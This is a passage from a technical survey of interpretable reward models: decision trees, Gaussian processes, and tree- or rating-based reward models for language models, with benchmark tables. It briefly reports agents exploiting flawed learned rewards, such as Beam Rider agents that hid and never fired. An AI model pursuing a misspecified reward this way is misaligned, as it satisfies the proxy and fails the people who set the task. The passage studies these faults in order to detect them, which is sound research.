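where w and b are learned and β sets how sharp the split is. The soft reward is the average of all the leaf values, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. If leaves worth 0 and 1 meet at an altitude of 50 and the probability of reaching the better leaf rises with β = 0.1, the reward is 0.5 at the boundary, 0.73 at 60 and 0.95 at 80. The agent then has a reason to keep a margin.

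Soft splits also make training simpler. Small changes in w and b produce small changes in the reward, so gradient descent can adjust all the splits and leaves together to fit the comparisons. This replaces the greedy search and the even spreading of returns. Soft trees can also take images as input, which a tree that tests one pixel at a time would handle poorly.

The tree becomes harder to read because each split combines many attributes and a soft reward mixes the values of every leaf. Kalra and Brown also tested a hard version, which uses only the leaf with the highest probability, so that a person can trace the reward through a few splits.

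| Task and measure | Soft tree | Hard tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, average reward out of 200 | 191 | 200 | 156 |
| Grid of handwritten digits 0–3, share of the best possible return | 98% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Grid of handwritten digits 0–9, share of the best possible return | 97% | 93% | 98% |
| Breakout, typical score | 29 | 17 | 49 |
| Beam Rider, typical score | 95 | 64 | 255 |

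The figures for the digits come from the better of two kinds of leaf. The figures for Breakout and Beam Rider, two Atari games, come from the better of two training variants, and "typical" there means the average of the middle half of the results. The hard trees did well on the simple tasks but lost more performance on the games, where even the soft trees scored far below the neural network. Results varied widely between runs, and in one of the two Breakout variants the hard trees did better than the soft ones.

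Reading the trees still revealed a fault in the reward learned for CartPole, a task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and must keep the cart on its track. In the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the end of the track. Plots of the tree's three splits showed that it had learned about the pole's angle but had no clear boundary for the cart's position. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, because an agent trained on the tree performs well until conditions change. When the cart started at the edge of its permitted range, agents trained on the trees scored about 8 out of 200, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward. The neural network had the same fault, but the researchers could find it only by training an agent.

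In Beam Rider, the splits operate on raw pixels, so Kalra and Brown interpreted them by looking at the frames that each split sent most strongly to either side. The tree gave no reward for a yellow flash that appears when the agent destroys an enemy ship, possibly because a similar flash appears when the agent loses a life. Agents trained on this reward hid at the side of the screen and never fired. The 16-leaf tree for the digits 0 to 9 was already hard to interpret, although its agents did well.

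### Gaussian processes for robots

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, avoid credit assignment by giving a reward only to the trajectory as a whole:

R(ξ) = f(Ψ(ξ))

Ψ is a short list of summary attributes of a trajectory, such as average speed and the smallest distance to another car, and f has a Gaussian process prior. A trajectory is then an option like a flat, so the probit likelihood and Laplace approximation apply as before. However, the model cannot be used to compute a reward for a single step, so the robot has to choose among complete trajectories.

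To select questions, they maximise information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer given f)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and equals 1 for a fair coin toss. The first term favours questions whose answer the model cannot predict. The second penalises questions that the person would find hard to answer, such as a choice between two equally good trajectories, because the answer would be uncertain even if f were known. The table compares this rule with qEUBO on the three pairs of flats used earlier to illustrate qEUBO, with σ = 1.

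| Pair of flats | Estimated utilities | qEUBO | Information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 and 0.9 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 1.0 and 0.5 | 1.38 | 0.42 |
| Uncertain and unpromising | 0 and 0 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Information gain ranks the unpromising pair first by a small margin, because it is designed for learning the whole reward, not just finding the best option. A later paper by the same team, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), adapts the rule for finding the best trajectory by requiring each question to include the current favourite. This version came closest to the best trajectory when data were very limited.

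In a study in the 2020 paper, ten people taught a robot arm a form of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets different scores. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, and was not given the targets' locations. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods and five random questions for testing.

| | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of the robot's final shot, out of 9 |
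|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear model, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The Gaussian process with chosen questions did significantly better than both alternatives on both measures. But the linear model could not have succeeded at this task, because its best shot is always at an extreme of speed and angle, which rules out a target in the middle. The Gaussian process also becomes less effective as the number of attributes grows. In the 2023 simulations, it did worse than the linear model on a swimming robot with ten attributes when the true reward was linear, though it was still improving after 200 questions. The aircraft tasks had 30 attributes, but a decision tree can leave out the irrelevant ones.

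Recent work continues to use Gaussian processes and information gain. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) applies both to personalising vibration feedback. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a linear model's error rate in predicting preferences never fell below 10%, while a Gaussian process kept improving. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also selects questions by information gain, but it uses a linear reward and models which features a person will pay attention to in each question. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) makes it practical to estimate uncertainty in models with many parameters by tracking it in only a few directions.

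### Combining the two approaches

A Gaussian process can also assign credit to single steps. If the step reward R has a Gaussian process prior, each return is a sum of jointly normal variables and is therefore normal itself. The covariance between two returns is

Cov(G(ξ), G(ξ′)) = Σₛ Σₜ k(xₛ, x′ₜ)

which adds up the kernel over every pair of steps. The usual method then works with this covariance and gives an estimate, with a margin of error, for every step.

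With the kernel of a fixed tree, this becomes a more stable version of the least-squares method that Bewley and Lecue rejected. The three flights in the earlier example have estimated returns of 20, 10 and 25. Suppose each leaf's reward has a prior standard deviation of 1 and the error in each return has a standard deviation of 5.

| Leaf | True reward | Least squares | Even spreading | Normal prior |
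|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.09 |
| Third, one step only | 1 | 6 | 1.25 | 0.15 |

The normal prior keeps most of the gap between high and low flying without giving the third leaf an extreme reward. The estimate for that leaf is too low, but its standard deviation of 0.99 correctly shows that one step gives almost no information about the leaf's reward.

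These experiments do not show whether trees or Gaussian processes make better reward models. Bewley and colleagues compared their trees with neural networks, as did Kalra and Brown, while Bıyık and colleagues compared their Gaussian process with a linear model and with other ways of choosing questions. The aircraft tasks would suit a direct comparison, because their true rewards are published and range from a purely linear function to one with four jumps.

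## Learned rewards for language models

The options can be a language model's answers instead of flats. Developers collect comparisons between answers to the same prompt, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores to train the language model or to pick the best of several answers. They usually have far more data than one tenant's thirty choices. For example, *UltraFeedback*, a common training set, has about 62,000 comparisons. But answers are text, so they don't come with ready-made features like rent or pet policy that a model can use.

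### From text to a number

The usual reward model is itself a language model. *ToolRM* (2025) describes the standard recipe, which replaces the network's final layer with a linear one that outputs a single number. The rest of the network turns a prompt x and a response y into an embedding z, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the reward is

r(x, y) = θᵀz

where θ holds the weights of the new layer. Training minimises the average of

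ln(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))))

over all comparisons, where y⁺ is the winner and y⁻ the loser. This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability. A comparison costs 0.13 if the winner's reward is higher by 2, and 0.97 if it is lower by 0.5.

Because people compare only responses to the same prompt, the zero point of the rewards is arbitrary for each prompt. Developers often add a penalty that pulls rewards towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring a reward model's uncertainty, explains why this matters when several models are used together. If two models agree on every comparison but one gives rewards that are all higher by 5, the standard deviation between their rewards is 3.5, which could be mistaken for serious doubt.

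Neither a tree nor a Gaussian process works well on raw text. A tree needs attributes to split on, and a Gaussian process needs a measure of similarity. Shared words are a poor measure, since "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is not safe" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. As with the patients' messages, tree builders have a language model rate each response on a few named qualities, while users of Gaussian processes usually use the response's embedding. A tree could also split on the numbers in an embedding, but people couldn't interpret the resulting tree. *LILO* (2025) has a language model turn a person's written feedback into comparisons, then fits a Gaussian process to the numerical settings under discussion, so the kernel never has to compare texts.

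### A tree on five ratings

Min Li (2025) presents the best-known decision-tree reward model in *Interpreting Language Model Preferences Through the Lens of Decision Trees*, a post on the website of RLHFlow, an open-source project on learning from human feedback. The model uses HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

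Li started with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a Bradley–Terry reward model, and trained a new final layer to predict the five ratings, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. For each pair of responses, Li subtracted one set of predicted ratings from the other and fitted a tree of depth three to the differences. The tree has at most eight leaves, and each leaf stores the share of training pairs that reach it in which the first response won.

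The resulting model scored 95.4 on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The original Skywork model scored 94.3. A smaller version, based on an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 94.5, compared with 93.1 for the corresponding Skywork model. The larger model led the ranking that Li published in January 2025.

Researchers have since moved towards other tests. RewardBench 2 appeared in 2025, and *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure safety. *Judging the Justification* (2026) uses RM-Bench and HelpSteer3, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses PPE and JudgeBench. Li's post reports results only on the original RewardBench, where the leading models had little room left to improve.

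### What the tree contributed

The tree may not have contributed to the gain of 1.1 points. Li both trained on the ratings and added a tree, but did not test either change alone. Each predicted rating is a linear function of the same embedding that the Skywork model used, so a weighted sum of the ratings would be an ordinary reward model with different weights. Fitting such a sum to the same comparisons would show whether the tree improves on it.

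Training on ratings can raise a reward model's RewardBench score without a decision tree. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, which combines predicted ratings in a weighted sum. ArmoRM scored 89.0, while the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its embedding scored 83.6. Those scores include a category that Li did not use, and on Li's four categories the averages are 90.8 and 84.7.

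Like other trees on attribute differences, Li's tree assigns no utilities, so its choices can form a cycle. According to Li, the larger model's tree makes fine distinctions around helpfulness differences of ±0.03. A tree can produce a cycle if it chooses the more helpful response when helpfulness differs by more than 0.03, and otherwise the more correct one.

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness |
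|---|---|---|
| P | 3.04 | 2.0 |
| Q | 3.02 | 2.5 |
| R | 3.00 | 3.0 |

Q beats P and R beats Q on correctness, because each pair is nearly tied on helpfulness. But P beats R on helpfulness, where they differ by 0.04. If a program keeps the winner of each comparison and compares it with the next response, the final choice depends on the order. The program chooses R if it starts with P and Q, P if it starts with Q and R, and Q if it starts with R and P.

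A person who ignores tiny differences might make cyclic choices, so a description of someone's choices can be accurate even if it contains a cycle. In a reward, however, a cycle is a serious fault, because standard reinforcement learning needs one number per response. RewardBench cannot reveal this fault because it tests only which response in a pair is better.

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy, a function that turns each response's ratings into a single number before any comparison. That function could be a tree. DT-PBO's method, applied to the ratings of single responses, would give each leaf a utility and could not produce cycles, but a tree with eight leaves would leave many responses tied.

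### Weights that depend on the prompt

ArmoRM predicts 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, honesty and safety, from a fixed embedding. A small network then reads the embedding of the prompt and assigns each rating a weight. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. Safety can therefore count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when it asks for help with algebra. The reward is

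R = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) (rᵢ − λᵢ v)

where gᵢ(x) is the weight of rating i for prompt x, rᵢ is the rating, and v is the predicted verbosity. Wang and colleagues found that most of the ratings rose with verbosity. They therefore chose each λᵢ so that the corrected rating had no correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset.

Suppose one response has a helpfulness of 3.5 and a verbosity of 3, and another has a helpfulness of 3.2 and a verbosity of 1. With λ = 0.3, the corrected values are 2.6 and 2.9, so the shorter response now ranks higher. The correction could also penalise an answer that needs to be long, because λ is the same for every prompt.

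For any one prompt, ArmoRM is a linear model that a person can read as a list of weights. Unlike Li's tree, it cannot produce cycles. But a neural network sets the weights, and nobody can see why a prompt gets the ones it does. Jiang and colleagues point out that the ratings are unexplained too, as they were in the tree for patients' messages. Their own method uses a language model to rewrite a response to be, for example, less helpful or more harmful, and checks whether the reward model's choice changes. The method works with any reward model.

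### What the trees suggested about judges

Li also used trees to compare human judges with language models, which many developers now use instead of people to judge responses. Li asked 34 models, all from 2024 or earlier, to choose between the two responses in each of 2,448 pairs from HelpSteer2, and fitted a tree to each judge's choices. These trees split on ratings given by people rather than predicted ratings.

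The trees for people and for GPT-4o looked much alike. Both split first on helpfulness, then on correctness, then on coherence. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, split first on verbosity, and Li concludes that this model overvalues long answers. Across all the judges, the models that agreed least with people tended to rely most on verbosity.

The similarity between people and GPT-4o is less informative than it looks, because "overall helpfulness" is nearly the same question as "which response is better?" A tree that splits on it first reveals little about what makes a response good. The result for verbosity is more interesting, but verbosity is correlated with other qualities, so the tree may have split on the wrong one. Li averaged the importance of each attribute over 100 trees fitted to resampled data, which guards against unstable splits but not against correlated attributes.

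The order of the responses also affected the models' choices. Li showed every pair in both orders, and even the most consistent model picked the same response less than 80% of the time. Five models did so less than 10% of the time. Some reversals may reflect ties, since the models had to choose one response. Li discarded reversed choices and dropped the least consistent models, so the trees for different judges describe different sets of pairs.

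A standard prompt for judges, reproduced in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), tells the model to ignore order and length. Order effects persist in newer work. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, an ordinary judge lost 5.4 percentage points of accuracy on PPE without a correction for order.

### Gaussian processes on embeddings

A reward model with a linear final layer becomes a Gaussian process once its weights θ have a normal prior, for the same reason that a fixed tree is one. If each weight has mean zero and variance 1/λ, the kernel is

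k(z, z′) = zᵀz′ / λ

DT-PBO's kernel has the same form but uses a list of leaves in place of the embedding. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses this construction to guide a language model's search through possible reasoning steps, but learns from numerical rewards instead of comparisons.

With comparisons, the Laplace approximation gives the reward of a response a standard deviation of √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where

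H = λI + Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over all comparisons, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the winner and loser. Each weight w equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the winner wins, so comparisons with p near 1/2 get the most weight. The matrix has one row per embedding dimension. With 2,000 dimensions, it has 4 million entries, whereas a matrix with one row per response in UltraFeedback would have about 15 billion.

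*RewardUQ* tested this Bayesian linear layer against three alternatives. The first trains several small networks on the same embedding, the second trains several lightly modified copies of the whole language model, and the third randomly switches off different parts of one network. All three measure uncertainty by how much the resulting predictions disagree. The models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and the three training sets contained about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons.

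The main score rewards confident correct predictions on RewardBench and penalises confident wrong ones:

score = C / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − W / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

Here a is the model's accuracy, C is the share of all predictions that are confident and correct, and W is the share that are confident and wrong. A model with a = 0.8, C = 0.4 and W = 0.04 scores 0.37.

The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but did worse than the group of small networks when trained on UltraFeedback. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the embedding fixed, including the Bayesian layer, did much better when the embedding came from a network already trained as a reward model. With a general-purpose network, they did worse than methods that adjust the network. The quality of a Gaussian process on text thus depends heavily on the embedding, but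 the Gaussian process does not account for uncertainty in the embedding, much as DT-PBO does not account for uncertainty about its splits.

Two simplifications affect these results. To save time, *RewardUQ* sets every w to 1, although p(1 − p) never exceeds 1/4. Where data are plentiful, this makes the standard deviation too small by a factor of at least two, which a scaling factor can partly correct. The test also counts a prediction as confident only if the two responses' reward intervals do not overlap. If each reward has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the difference has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so it may be clear which response is better even though the intervals overlap widely.

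All four methods were reasonably calibrated in the two models that *RewardUQ* examined closely, with an average gap between predicted and observed frequencies below 0.1. The study did not train language models on the rewards or include a Gaussian process with a radial basis function or Matérn kernel.

### Scarce data and disagreement

A predicted probability of 0.5 can mean that the model has too little data or that people are evenly divided. If p is the share of raters who prefer the first response, the variance of one rater's answer is the variance of the model's belief about p plus the expected value of p(1 − p), and more data reduce only the first term.

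| What the model believes about p | Predicted probability | Variance from scarce data | Variance from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is certainly 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| It is 0.1 or 0.9, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Asking more raters would help only in the second case. The methods in *RewardUQ* measure the uncertainty that comes from scarce data. They treat the reward as a fixed number and all disagreement as randomness in the Bradley–Terry model.

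That model can represent an even split only by giving both responses the same reward. It therefore cannot distinguish two nearly identical answers from a joke and a serious reply that each appeal strongly to half the raters. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) predicts both a mean and a standard deviation for each response. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a similar model, in which

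P(y₁ over y₂) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where r is the mean reward of a response and s its standard deviation.

Comparisons alone cannot determine both r and s, because they don't fix the scale the two share. The same was true of the tenant's utilities and σ. A convention could fix one overall scale, but people compare only responses to the same prompt, so the scale could differ from prompt to prompt. A large s on one prompt therefore doesn't necessarily mean more disagreement than a small s on another.

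Fang and colleagues fix the scale by labeling whether each response exceeds a low quality threshold, set at 0, and a high one, set at 1. If a response exceeds the low threshold 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, then r = 1 and s = 1. If the first figure is 69% instead, r is still 1 but s is 2, so opinions of that response vary more.

Fang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on several datasets in which raters had often disagreed. When they trained on one of these, MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench was 71.7% for Bradley–Terry, 73.2% for the model with variances, and between 78.4% and 82.1% with threshold labels added. The gain did not carry over to the part of PPE that tests human preferences, where Bradley–Terry scored 59.3% and two versions with threshold labels scored 56.3% and 58.2%. When they trained on HelpSteer3 instead, the labels improved accuracy on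 both benchmarks.

The threshold labels came from other reward models and language models, not from people. The improvement may therefore come from the extra supervision rather than from the better account of disagreement. Each response also received only one score from its source, so the labels contain no direct information about how much people differ.

Lowering the reward of responses with a large s led to better selections, as judged by another reward model. Unlike a penalty for scarce data, which is a form of caution, this one penalises responses that people disagree about. It therefore favours bland answers over ones that some people love, which developers may or may not want.

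### How much a few readable features explain

A readable reward model is useful only if a few features account for most of what people prefer. Movva and colleagues tested this without choosing the features in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each input with a few active features, on the differences between the embeddings of paired responses. It had 32 features, about four of which were active for a typical pair. A language model then described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and a logistic regression used the features to predict which response people preferred.

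The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The comparison model is a fine-tuned reward model that takes the full text as input. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers.

| Dataset | Readable features | Fine-tuned reward model | Share of the gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
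| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

On average, the readable features achieved two-thirds of the possible gain. One feature showed that users of LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, even when the other response was unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and the other scores hardly changed.

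The features also revealed differences between raters. In Community Alignment, most people preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each person's preference on this one feature improved predictions slightly.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, asked how much of people's preferences any list of written criteria could capture. They used 317 million human judgements across 42 prediction tasks, such as predicting which papers win prizes and which jokes get votes. They estimate that criteria capture at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. A readable model would capture less, because these estimates rely on a neural network to combine the criteria and allow for criteria that nobody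 had yet found.

### Whether thresholds or interactions help

Movva and colleagues added up the effects of their features and did not test a tree. A shallow tree would probably do badly on such data. If four of the 32 features are active in each pair and all are equally common, any three given features are all inactive in 66% of pairs. In most of those pairs, a tree of depth three would have no information to base a prediction on, whereas a linear model uses whichever features are active.

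Interactions between features seem to add little in the closest available test. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten language-model judges score 2,000 answers on qualities such as truthfulness and clarity, then trained models to predict an overall preference score from those scores. An additive model with one curve per judge explained 57.5% of the variance, and a neural network that allowed interactions explained 57.8%. A linear model explained 54.4%, but it used only the judges' average or the best single judge, so the difference does not show that curves are better than straight lines. The preference scores came from a language model playing 14 characters, such as a child and a professor, so real people might combine qualities differently.

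Interactions between the prompt and the response may matter more. When Movva and colleagues predicted choices from full embeddings, adding these interactions raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674 on HH-RLHF, the dataset that their readable features explained worst. The average AUC over the datasets rose only from 0.717 to 0.726. ArmoRM's prompt-dependent weights are one way to include these interactions.

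Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, also report that interactions matter on HH-RLHF. When they added response length, refusals, toxicity and similarity to the prompt to models that read the text, the AUC rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. They added these features and their interactions with the text at the same time, so the gain does not show how much the interactions contribute. Part of the gain may also come from a weak baseline, since the reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on text alone reached 0.789 on a filtered version of the same dataset.

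A direct test would be to fit a linear model, an additive model and a small utility tree to the same readable features, and compare their predictions on new pairs. Movva and colleagues have published their code, and their features would suit this test.
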